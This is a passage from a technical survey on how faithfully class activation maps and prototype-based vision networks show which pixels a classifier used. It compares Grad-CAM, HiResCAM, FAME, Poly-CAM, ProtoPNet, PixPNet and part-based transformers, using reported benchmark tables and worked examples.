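Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised the map for networks with a very simple ending. After the last convolutional layer, such a network averages each unit's map into a single number, a step called global average pooling. A linear classifier then multiplies each average by a weight and adds up the products, with a separate set of weights for each class. If *a* is a unit's response in a cell and *w* is the class's weight for that unit, the class score, apart from a constant called the bias, is

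sum over units of *w* × (average of *a* over cells).

The order of adding and averaging makes no difference, so the score also equals

average over cells of (sum over units of *w* × *a*).

The sum in brackets gives one number per cell, and these numbers are the class activation map.

This example uses a grid of 2 by 2 cells and two units, A and B. For the class "bus", unit A has a weight of 3 and unit B has a weight of −1.

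| Cell | Unit A | Unit B | Class activation map | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 6 | 0 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Top right | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −4 | −1 |
| All cells | average 2 | average 2 | average 4 | sum 4 |

The pooled averages give a score of 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4. Dividing each map value by the number of cells gives that cell's exact contribution to the score, and these contributions also add up to 4.

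The score cannot be divided among pixels in the same way. Suppose that unit A reaches 6 in the top-left cell only when its receptive field contains both a tyre and a wheel arch, and drops to 0 if either is missing. If nothing else changes, painting over the tyre lowers the bus score by 4.5 points, and so does painting over the arch. These losses add up to 9 points, but the cell contributed only 4.5, so any division between the tyre and the arch is a convention. Receptive fields also overlap, so one pixel may affect all four cells. Upsampling assigns the full value of 18 to the pixels under the top-left cell, whether or not those pixels show the tyre and the arch.

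Zhou and colleagues justify upsampling by noting that a unit responds to some pattern within its receptive field, but that pattern does not have to lie under the map cell.

The map also shows only what contributes to one class's score, not what favours that class over another. If the tyre adds 4.5 points to both the "bus" and "lorry" scores, it appears brightly on the map for "bus" but does nothing to raise the "bus" score above the "lorry" score.

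Many networks of the time did not end in pooling, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild and retrain them. Replacing the fully connected layers raised VGG's error on ImageNet from 31.2% to 33.4% and AlexNet's from 42.6% to 51.1%.

### What Grad-CAM averages away

Grad-CAM avoids the retraining. In AlexNet and VGG16, the class score depends on each cell of each map separately, so no single weight links a unit to a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the gradient instead, which is the change in the class score for a very small change in a cell. They average it over the unit's map:

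weight of a unit = average over cells of ∂(class score)/∂(unit's response in the cell).

Grad-CAM weights each unit by the gradient of the class score, averaged over the cells of the unit's map. To get a cell's value, it multiplies each unit's response there by the unit's weight, adds the products, and sets negative totals to zero. In a network with average pooling, the gradient is the same in every cell of a unit's map, so averaging does not change it. The result then matches the class activation map except for its scale and the missing negative values.

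In other networks the gradient varies from cell to cell. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) showed that Grad-CAM can then highlight places the network did not use. The paper's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each response by the gradient in its own cell before adding up the units. The table compares the two methods for one unit in a network whose classifier has a separate weight for every cell. In such a network, each cell's weight is also its gradient.

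| Cell | Response | Weight | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 4 | −1 | −4 | 4 |

The average weight is 1, so Grad-CAM reproduces the unit's map. It makes the bottom-right cell as bright as the top-left one, although the bottom-right cell lowers the score. It also colours the bottom-left cell, which has no effect on the score. The HiResCAM values add up to 8, the unit's contribution to the score.

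Draelos and Carin found that, for two lung abnormalities in chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected a network that was using the correct organ.

HiResCAM's guarantee applies only to the last convolutional layer of networks that end in a single fully connected layer, with or without pooling before it. This excludes AlexNet and VGG16, which have three fully connected layers. The guarantee also covers only the cells of the map, not the input pixels behind them. Draelos and Carin report that HiResCAM's distance from "the locations the model used" is exactly zero, but they define those locations by each cell's contribution to the score, which is what HiResCAM computes. They call upsampling an "acceptable step" because convolutional networks typically preserve spatial relationships,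 but they do not test it.

### Highlighting pixels the network cannot see

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network in which some pixels could not affect the output. They removed the final pooling layer from a VGG16, so the last maps had 14 rows of cells. In the first fully connected layer, they fixed every weight from the lower nine rows at zero, then trained the network on ImageNet. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 87.0% of photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network without this restriction.

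The block makes the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows invisible to the classifier, or 24% of the image. This strip is much thinner than the nine blocked rows of cells because the receptive fields of the upper five rows extend below those rows. A field in this layer is 196 pixels wide, by the recursion for theoretical fields. The fifth row of cells is centred 72 pixels from the top, so its fields end at pixel row 170, where the strip begins.

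Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the visible area and another of the same kind in the strip. One set combined pieces of ImageNet photographs, and an image generator produced the other. For each heatmap they calculated

(root of the summed squares of the values in the strip) / (root of the summed squares of all values).

A correct map would score 0% and an evenly bright one 49%. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on the composite photographs and 21.6% on the generated images. Six related methods scored between 18.5% and 55.8%, and only HiResCAM scored 0%.

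Grad-CAM fails here for the reason shown in the last table. A unit that responds to fur gets a positive average weight because of the animal at the top. Grad-CAM then applies that weight to the whole map, including the bright patch over the animal at the bottom. A map that marks both animals would look like a success to a viewer.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a much simpler network with random weights and one convolutional layer. If the classifier ignores the lower half and the layer has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive in every cell whose patch of the image is not black. This is weaker evidence than the result for the trained network, because with random weights the average has to be positive. The sum over units is as likely to be negative as positive, and Grad-CAM sets the negative sums to zero.

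The experiment is fairly narrow because the network was artificial and the effect needs a classifier that treats some cells differently from others. ResNets and GoogLeNet pool their last maps, so their classifiers cannot ignore a row of cells, and Grad-CAM cannot fail in this way when applied to that layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave an extension to ResNet-like networks for future work.

HiResCAM correctly assigns nothing to the lower nine rows of cells, which the classifier ignores. Upsampling the map then leaves the bottom 61% of the image blank, which suggests that none of those pixels can affect the score. That is true only of the bottom 24% of the image. The other 37% can still affect the score through the receptive fields of the upper cells. The experiment does not show how much these pixels matter in practice, but they lie towards the lower edges of the fields, where influence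 is usually weak.

### Silencing one cell

To find out which pixels a cell depends on in a particular photograph, Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, alter the photograph until the cell stops responding. They adapted a technique that they had originally used to fool networks. For one cell of the last 7 by 7 grid, it works as follows:

1. Add up the absolute responses of all units in that cell, and ignore every other cell.
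2. Calculate the gradient of this total with respect to each pixel.
3. Change the image by −1/255 × gradient / (largest absolute gradient), so that the most influential pixel moves by one brightness level and the others by less.
4. Repeat up to 500 times, which drives the cell's responses towards zero.
5. Take the absolute difference between the altered image and the original, blur it slightly and scale it to its own maximum.

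The bright areas of the resulting map are the pixels that changed most. If a cell depended only on the pixels beneath it, the changes would stay within its own block.

In a photograph of a bear, some map cells of a ResNet-101 depended on small areas such as the head or an ear, while others depended on regions that spread over the body and into the background. In face-recognition networks, the cells of a 34-layer network depended on areas close to their own positions, but top-row cells in networks with 50 and 101 layers depended on the middle of the face. Zhang and Günther conclude that upsampled maps of deep networks can be misleading.

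This part of their evidence consists of example images, and they do not report how far the changes lay from each cell or what share of cells depended on distant regions. Geometry could also explain some of the shift in the top row, because half of such a cell's field lies outside the photograph. Kim and colleagues measured a bell-shaped field in ResNets with a standard deviation of 60 pixels. If that field is centred on a cell 16 pixels below the upper edge and the part outside the photograph is cut off, the average source of influence is about 54 pixels below the edge. The face networks may differ, but any network with wide fields should show some inward shift.

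The results are also ambiguous because the method finds changes that silence a cell, which can include adding a pattern that suppresses it. A background pixel might therefore change a lot without having contributed to the original response. Covering the region and measuring the cell again would help to show whether the region contributed. Even so, the examples are consistent with the wide fields that Kim and colleagues measured.

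Zhang and Günther's numerical comparison concerns class decisions. They made heatmaps for 5,000 ImageNet photographs, removed the pixels from each photograph where its heatmap was brightest, and measured how much this harmed the network's prediction. Higher scores mean more harm.

| Share of pixels removed | Grad-CAM | FAME |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 30% | 1.04 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 2.26 | 2.17 |

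FAME is better at picking out the most important pixels, but its advantage disappears once half the image has been removed. The test favors FAME because FAME builds its map by searching for pixel changes that lower the class score. HiResCAM's scores were practically identical to Grad-CAM's, as expected from the algebra for networks with pooling.

### Spilled pills and a patch of floor

Vision transformers make the problem worse because each layer lets any image patch use information directly from any other patch, whereas information from a distant pixel has to pass through many layers in a convolutional network. Nothing in a transformer's architecture keeps the cause of a response close to its location.

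Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied this in CLIP's vision transformer. They trained sparse autoencoders to split each layer's responses into features that ideally each have one clear meaning. People usually interpret such a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. Han and colleagues instead traced its activation back to the image with AttnLRP, a method that works backward through the network, dividing the activation value among the inputs of each layer.

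One feature, which Han and colleagues call "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor, but the trace led to spilled pills elsewhere in the photograph. According to them, the feature responds only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face.

To check the traces, the researchers inserted patches into a blank image in order of importance. Patches that the trace ranked highly restored a feature's activation faster than patches where the feature itself was most active. This held across the layers they tested, with a small gain even for features that seemed well localised. A longer account, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), reports that AttnLRP also did best on this test among the tracing methods. The insertion test is good evidence because it manipulates the image, though a few patches on a blank background are unlike anything the network saw in training.

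Han and colleagues also examined 100 features in each layer by eye. Before layer 9, they found few features whose activation lay away from its cause, and all of those belonged to an extra position that the network uses to summarise the whole image. The share of such features peaked at about 14% in layer 22. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. If the figure is roughly right, location is a fair guide to the cause for most features, even in that layer. But the activation map alone does not show which features are the exceptions.

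### Sharper maps

Some researchers have tried to improve class activation maps by adding detail, because the maps are coarse. *CAMERAS*, by Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, reports that interpolation supplies 99.9% of the values when software stretches a 7 by 7 map over an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, take the detail from earlier layers, whose maps have more cells. They enlarge the coarse map of the last layer, multiply it by a map from an earlier layer, and repeat this with still earlier layers. Before each multiplication, they divide the earlier layer's map by its local average, so that multiplying redistributes brightness within a region without changing the total much. For example, if the coarse map has a value of 10 over four small cells and the earlier map has values of 0, 0, 4 and 4 there, dividing the earlier map by its average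 of 2 gives 0, 0, 2 and 2. Multiplying by 10 then gives 0, 0, 20 and 20 in the sharper map.

In a photograph of a spotted salamander, Poly-CAM highlighted the spots, while other methods highlighted the whole animal. Englebert and colleagues also measured two standard scores on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. For the insertion score, they started with a blurred copy of each photograph, restored the pixels that were brightest in the map first, and averaged the class probability along the way. For the deletion score, they started with the original photograph and blurred those pixels first, so a lower score is better.

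| Network and method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| VGG16, best Poly-CAM version | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, best Poly-CAM version | 0.67 | 0.28 |

The gains are consistent but small. Englebert and colleagues warn that both procedures create unnatural images, and they regard visual inspection as the gold standard. Relying on visual inspection is risky because viewers favor maps that match their expectations.

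Poly-CAM cannot show that a distant part of the picture made a cell bright. It multiplies the coarse map by activations from earlier layers, so the product is zero wherever the coarse map is zero. If pills on one side of the picture made a cell bright over bare floor on the other side, Poly-CAM would highlight the edges of the floorboards and leave the pills dark.

CAMERAS runs the network on several enlarged copies of the photograph, up to about 1,000 pixels across, and keeps the copies that receive the same label as the original. It enlarges the last layer's maps and their gradients to a common size, averages the maps and the gradients separately over those copies, and multiplies the two averages. Jalwana and colleagues report up to 27.5% fewer errors in the pointing game, which tests whether the brightest pixel lies on the right object.

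Enlarging the input does bring the pixels that can affect a cell closer to it. ResNet-50's theoretical receptive field is 483 pixels wide, which is wider than an ordinary 224-pixel input but only about half the width of a 1,000-pixel copy. In that copy, the field covers the equivalent of 108 pixels of the original photograph. But the network classified the original, where the fields covered more of the image. An enlarged copy can get the same label for different reasons, for example if the network recognises a dog by its fur in the enlarged copy and by its outline at the usual size. CAMERAS also still places each cell's value directly beneath the cell.

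More recent methods learn to enlarge a map. *JAFAR* (2025) fits a transformer's enlarged maps to the content of the image and produces noticeably sharper Grad-CAM pictures than older upsampling methods. An edge that follows a dog's outline in these pictures may come from the photograph, so it is not evidence that the network used the outline.

### Finding the object and being faithful

Researchers often judge a heatmap by how well it covers the labelled object. But Draelos and Carin argue that a faithful map should sometimes miss the object. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful map highlights the tracks and has a low IoU with the labelled train.

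Their own comparison shows that a map can overlap an object better while misrepresenting the cells' contributions. For a ResNet-34 with one fully connected layer and no average pooling, Grad-CAM distorted those contributions, unlike HiResCAM, but overlapped the labelled objects better, with an IoU of 31.8% against 29.1%. They also showed 250 pairs of maps from this network to crowd workers, who more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be the larger for 16 of 20 kinds of object, and the more focused on the object for 18. Grad-CAM had the better overlap because its extra spread happened to fall on more of the object.

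An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues supports the same conclusion, although they present it as a strength of Grad-CAM. They added invisible noise to a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG16 assigned a probability above 99.99% to "airliner". Grad-CAM's maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still marked the right animals. A map can therefore locate an object accurately even when the network assigns that object a probability near zero.

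The distinction matters most when researchers train a network to produce better maps. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, using a ResNet-50 to distinguish three kinds of tumour in 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. They compared ordinary training with a method that also rewards the network when the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped scan matches the original scan's map after the same flip or crop.

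| Measure | Ordinary training | With the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest pixel lies in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of total brightness in the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both measures of location improved. Of the three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that researchers should report location and faithfulness separately. The changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the spread between the five splits of the data, so the results are better read as inconclusive about whether faithfulness improved. The experiment covers one dataset, one network design and one random seed.

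Both networks classified pituitary tumours correctly more than 94% of the time, but the map's brightest pixel lay in the tumour in less than 13% of scans. The maps may be poor, or they may correctly show that the networks relied on regions outside the tumour. Location scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The second is possible because earlier work had found that a program can predict the type of tumour in these scans from what lies outside it, such as anatomy and the choice of slice.

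### What the maps are good for

A rough map is enough for many purposes, and class activation maps take little computation. Grad-CAM needs one ordinary run of the network and a partial run backwards. In Zhang and Günther's timing on 700 pairs of faces, Grad-CAM took about half a second per pair, FAME took 3 seconds, and a method that covers random parts of the image took more than 10.

The maps also depend on the class. In an image with a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer", whereas guided backpropagation and the deconvnet each give nearly the same visualization for both classes.

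Class activation maps also locate whole objects fairly well. Zhou and colleagues kept the region above 20% of a map's maximum and drew a box around its largest connected piece. They had trained the network without any boxes. On ImageNet, its top five guesses included the right class for 87% of photographs, and the right class with a good enough box for 57%. So when the network recognised the object, the box was good about two times out of three. With a more elaborate choice of boxes, the error on the test photographs was 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained with boxes. ImageNet photographs tend to have the subject in the centre, which probably helped.

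A coarse grid limits this accuracy. GoogLeNet's usual 7 by 7 maps gave an error of 49.3% on the first of these tests, compared with 43.0% for the rebuilt version's 14 by 14 maps. A location accurate enough to draw a box around a whole dog is much less useful for deciding whether the network relied on the dog's ear.

Selvaraju and colleagues provide some direct evidence of faithfulness. They covered patches of 2,510 photographs, measured the effect on the class score and compared the results with several kinds of heatmap. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps order all regions identically, was 0.25 for Grad-CAM, 0.21 for the original class activation map and 0.17 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM had the highest correlation of these three, but the agreement is weak.

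Such maps are most useful for raising suspicions that someone then tests. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses, and it classified only 82% of new images correctly. Grad-CAM suggested that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, the researchers found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures the same, and the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test. The map only had to highlight the head to raise the suspicion, and the retraining tested it without relying on the map.

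## Models built to explain by parts

Class activation maps explain networks designed only to classify accurately. The PASCAL-Part test found that units that reliably detect parts are rare in such networks, so some researchers build networks that have to compare parts of a photograph with stored examples. These comparisons determine the class score and serve as the explanation. For example, a bird is classified as a woodpecker because its head looks like the head of a woodpecker in a stored example. However, the picture of the matching part is usually a box drawn on an upsampled map, and the pixels that produced the match may lie outside the box.

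### How ProtoPNet draws its box

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. They tested it on CUB, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Ordinary convolutional layers turn a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a list of at least 128 numbers, one per unit. A prototype is a list of the same length, and each species has ten. The network then classifies the bird in four steps:

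1. Compare each prototype with each cell by adding up the squared differences between their numbers. Call this squared distance *d*².
2. Turn the distance into a similarity, log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + *ε*)), where *ε* is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite.
3. Keep the highest of the prototype's 49 similarities as its score.
4. Add up the scores for each species, with weights that favour the species' own prototypes.

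With *ε* = 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for identical lists, 4.6 for a squared distance of 0.01 and 0.7 for a squared distance of 1, so only close matches contribute much.

To produce the picture, the software enlarges the prototype's 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the photograph, then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the brightest 5% of the enlarged map's pixels. In Chen and colleagues' example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker matched one prototype at the head with a similarity of 6.5 and another at the wing with 4.4.

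The network learns its prototypes during training, which pulls some cell of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species and pushes all cells away from the prototypes of other species. Each prototype then takes on the exact values of the nearest cell in a training photograph of its species, so the network can show a real photograph for every prototype, with a box drawn in the same way. Nobody labels the parts for training, and people name the boxes "head" or "wing" afterwards.

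ProtoPNet's accuracy was 76% to 80%, at most 3.5 percentage points below that of ordinary networks with the same convolutional layers and sometimes above it. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such models, lists three reasons researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the final layer is simple, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first four steps support the first two reasons. The third reason relies on the box, which plays no role in the classification.

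The size of the box is also a poor guide to the match. Every map has a brightest 5%, about 2,500 pixels or a square 50 pixels wide, even if all 49 cells match about equally well. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, point out that in most networks used for such models, the average receptive field covers the whole photograph. The lowest average coverage they found was about 70%, for VGG19. Central pixels in the field usually matter most, so the box could still contain most of the evidence, but this has to be tested by experiment.

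### Changing pixels outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023), Sacha, Jura and colleagues took the prototype with the highest similarity to each CUB test photograph and drew a box around the brightest 10% of its map. They then changed only the pixels outside the box, using 40 small gradient steps to lower the similarity. If the match depended only on pixels in the box, the similarity would stay the same.

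They measured the drop in similarity as a fraction of its original value, and the shift of the box as 1 minus the IoU of the old and new boxes. The table gives the averages for ProtoPNet and three later variants, all with ResNet-34 as the convolutional part.

| Network | Fall in similarity | Shift of the box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
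| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |

In ProtoPNet, the prototype also fell behind an average of 13.5 prototypes of other species.

The logarithm makes the drops in similarity look smaller than they are. By the formula above, a 24% drop from a similarity of 4 means the squared distance is 2.7 times as large as before. The logarithm also makes the networks hard to compare, because TesNet measures similarity differently. Sacha and colleagues suspect that this different measure explains TesNet's good result, because TesNet did about as well when they removed its special training terms.

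The benchmark measures how much pixels outside the box can change a match when they are deliberately altered to disrupt it. Those pixels may contribute less in an unaltered photograph. Still, the results rule out what most users would assume, that the match depends only on what is inside the box. They also fit Zhang and Günther's examples of map cells that depend on distant pixels. With VGG16, which has narrower receptive fields, ProtoPNet's similarity fell by only 7.0%.

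### Matches that people would not expect

A box in the right place can still mislead if the network matches something other than the part a person sees there. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) took a correctly classified image of a bird and one of its strongest prototypes, such as a head, and searched for changes to the image that would lower the similarity at the original location and raise it at an absurd one. No pixel could change by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels, which is too little for people to see. In their examples, the network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, often with a very high similarity, and still named the right species.

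To measure how often this works, they tried the five strongest prototypes in each of 200 photographs and counted a photograph as a success if at least one match moved. The success rate was 99.5% with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34.

This experiment is weak evidence about position, because the changed pixels include those at the new location, but it does show that a cell can match a head prototype where nobody would see a head. Since tiny, carefully chosen changes also fool ordinary classifiers, the success rates do not show how often such matches occur in normal photographs.

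In their other experiment, which is closer to everyday use, they heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files, as might happen when data come from several sources. The networks classified 80% to 82% of test photographs correctly when those of the same 100 species were also compressed, but only 45% to 50% when none were. In the compressed photographs the matches looked sensible, for example a head with a head. Without the compression, the similarities dropped sharply, although the photographs looked almost the same to people. The networks had learned to rely on traces of compression, and the boxes could not have revealed this because they show only where a match is, not which property of the image mattered there.

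Compressing random training photographs of all species largely solved this problem. Accuracy on the original photographs was 76% to 78%, within 2 points of networks trained normally. Training on deliberately altered photographs cut the success rates of the invisible changes to 34% and 27%, but it also reduced accuracy by about 20 points, to 56% and 59%.

### Tying the match to its pixels

In their network, PixPNet, Carmichael and colleagues replaced the upsampled map with one that assigns each cell's similarity to every pixel in the cell's receptive field. Where fields overlap, the pixel gets the highest value. They also took the cells from shallower networks or earlier layers so that the fields would cover less of the photograph.

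To compare the two maps, they started with random pixels and restored the photograph's own pixels in order of brightness on each map. The last two columns show the share of pixels they had to restore before the prototype regained its original similarity.

| Layer | Average field, share of photograph | Accuracy | Restored, upsampled map | Restored, PixPNet map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, pooling 4 | 9.7% | 75.3% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
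| VGG16, pooling 4 | 15.7% | 76.4% | 35.5% | 7.0% |
| VGG19, pooling 4 | 22.8% | 77.1% | 99.9% | 21.4% |
| VGG16, pooling 5 | 52.5% | 79.8% | 55.5% | 32.0% |
| VGG19, pooling 5 | 70.4% | 80.1% | 92.9% | 43.4% |

PixPNet's map has a built-in advantage here, because restoring the whole receptive field of a match must also restore the match. But that is the guarantee a user needs, and upsampling does not provide it.

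Accuracy is about 5 points lower with the narrowest fields in the table than with the widest. But the more accurate versions have fields much larger than most parts of a bird. A field of 52.5% has the same area as a square 162 pixels wide, and one of 9.7% the same area as a square 70 pixels wide. ProtoPNet's published accuracies may be slightly too high for a fair comparison, because Carmichael and colleagues found that its code used the test photographs to guide training.

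Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only such network that truly localises to object parts. The design guarantees only that a match depends on pixels in the receptive field, regardless of what those pixels show. When the team checked prototypes against labelled bird parts, between 48% and 70% fell on the same part in at least 80% of photographs, compared with 25% for ProtoPNet. The check was fairly lenient because it used a region 72 pixels wide, which can include several neighbouring parts. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar problem in PIP-Net, another prototype network, where some prototypes mix several concepts, and offers users a way to separate them.

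Sacha and colleagues kept the usual architecture and changed the training. The network processes each photograph twice, the second time with everything outside the bright region masked. Training penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles in half of the training photographs. For ProtoPNet, the fall in similarity shrank from 23.7% to 1.7% and the shift of the box from 24.0% to 8.5%, with no loss of accuracy. Covering rectangles alone reduced the fall to 5.0% and raised accuracy by 2 points.

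The second pass lengthens training by about 40%, and the method does not suit every network. ProtoPool hardly improved, and the strongest setting cut ProtoTree's accuracy from 82.5% to 72.4%. This training also does not restrict the receptive field, so it reduces the influence of distant pixels without excluding them.

Some new models still make the original assumption. *OPAL* (2026) calls the image patch at a unit's strongest cell the "exact evidence" for that unit's contribution. This is true only if the cell's receptive field is no larger than the patch.

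### Encoding parts alone in transformers

Prototype networks increasingly use vision transformers. On the misalignment benchmark, similarity fell by only 0.07% for a transformer version of *ProtoQuant* (2026), compared with 6.80% for a convolutional version. But resistance to harmful changes does not show that the evidence is local, since a match could be hard to disturb because it draws on the whole bird.

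A more direct test is to give the network only the part. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, removed all patches outside each explained region before the transformer processed it. They also retrained the last layers under this restriction, since a network that has only processed whole photographs may fail on fragments simply because they are unfamiliar. The CUB accuracies were:

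| Network | Whole photograph | Regions alone | Regions alone, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |

The last column is the fairer measure. PDiscoFormer recovers almost all of its accuracy there, so most of that accuracy does not require information from outside the regions. ProtoPNet remains 29 points short of full recovery.

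However, an ordinary PDiscoFormer does use information from outside a part. When Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part with the average colour, the part kept 66% of its original evidence in PDiscoFormer and 84% in ProtoPNet. The remaining evidence must have come mostly from elsewhere in the photograph.

Their own network, IsoPartFormer, learns without labels to divide the bird into six parts. It processes each part alone and each pair of parts together. The explanation lists every part and pair as a separate item, and the class score is the exact sum of these items. On CUB, this design lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points with a very large transformer (91.9% against 92.6%) and by 1.5 points with a smaller one. The rank correlation between the contribution listed for a part and the effect of removing that part was 0.94, and no other network exceeded 0.34. This is strong evidence that an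 explanation by regions can be faithful without much loss of accuracy, although the regions need not match parts that people have names for.

### A small field without a part detector

BagNets restrict receptive fields further. They are variants of ResNet in which most filters cover only one cell, so the field stays small however many layers there are. *This actually looks like that* (2024) replaced the usual ResNet-50 in a prototype network with a BagNet.

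*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) used BagNets to test whether a small receptive field makes a network respond to the right part. It studied concept bottleneck models, which first score named concepts such as "curved beak" and then predict the species from those scores. The most restricted model uses BagNet-33, whose cells each depend on 33 by 33 pixels and are spaced 8 pixels apart. For each of 112 concepts, the model compares every cell with a learned list of numbers and keeps the highest similarity. This resembles ProtoPNet with one prototype per concept, except that people chose and labelled the concepts.

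In the original CUB data, one person marked the attributes of each photograph. Most researchers instead give every photograph of a species that species' majority label for each attribute, so a photograph can be labelled as having a grey tail when the tail is out of view. The two sets of labels agree in only about 82% of cases.

Saralajew and colleagues trained each network on the species-wide concept labels, froze it, and fitted a simple classifier to its concept scores to see how much information about the species those scores contain.

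| Network | Concepts correct | Species correct, from concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The best classifier reached 37.5% when given human annotations of each photograph instead of network scores. The annotations are noisy, so this is not a strict upper limit. But the ResNet's scores evidently contain much more information about the species than the concepts they are named after, and most of that extra information disappears with small receptive fields. Changing the network alters more than the receptive field, so the size of this effect is approximate.

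Saralajew and colleagues next tested whether BagNet-33's concept scores came from the right part of the bird. For each concept, they found the cell with the highest similarity and measured its distance from the point where people had marked the part. They included only concepts that were present, that the model had detected, and whose part was visible. The table shows how often the cell lay within 34 pixels of the point.

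| Part | Trained on species-wide labels | Trained on labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

A stricter test used pairs of concepts that share a description but belong to different parts, such as a brown wing and a brown back. It measured how often the strongest cell for one concept was closer to that concept's part than to the other's. Guessing would score 0.5, and the model scored 0.519 with species-wide labels and 0.569 with labels for each photograph.

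The labels explain the preference for heads. If every photograph of a species has the label "grey tail", any patch that identifies the species also predicts the grey tail, and a bird's head identifies its species well. A small receptive field cannot prevent this, because the head fits inside it. The small field ensures that the score depends only on the 33 by 33 pixels behind the strongest cell, so readers can tell which pixels caused the response, but the tail concept's map may still highlight heads. Labelling each photograph separately weakens the shortcut, because the tail label then varies between birds of the same species.

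The distances could make the model look somewhat worse than it is. A wing has only one marked point, so a cell on the wing tip may be closer to the point for another part. Neighbouring parts are also close together in a photograph 224 pixels wide. But these problems affect both versions of the model, so they cannot easily explain the difference between the two.

Covering parts of the bird gives independent support. In the model with species-wide labels, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring other parts lowered their concepts' scores by only 0.135. The concept embedding model, a widely used model with full-image receptive fields, responded even less. Blurring the relevant part lowered its scores by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice the effect of blurring a random area, yet changed the predicted species in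 19% of cases. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports a similar lack of response in a model trained without human concept labels. Deleting the relevant region left that model's scores on CUB at 87% of their original value.
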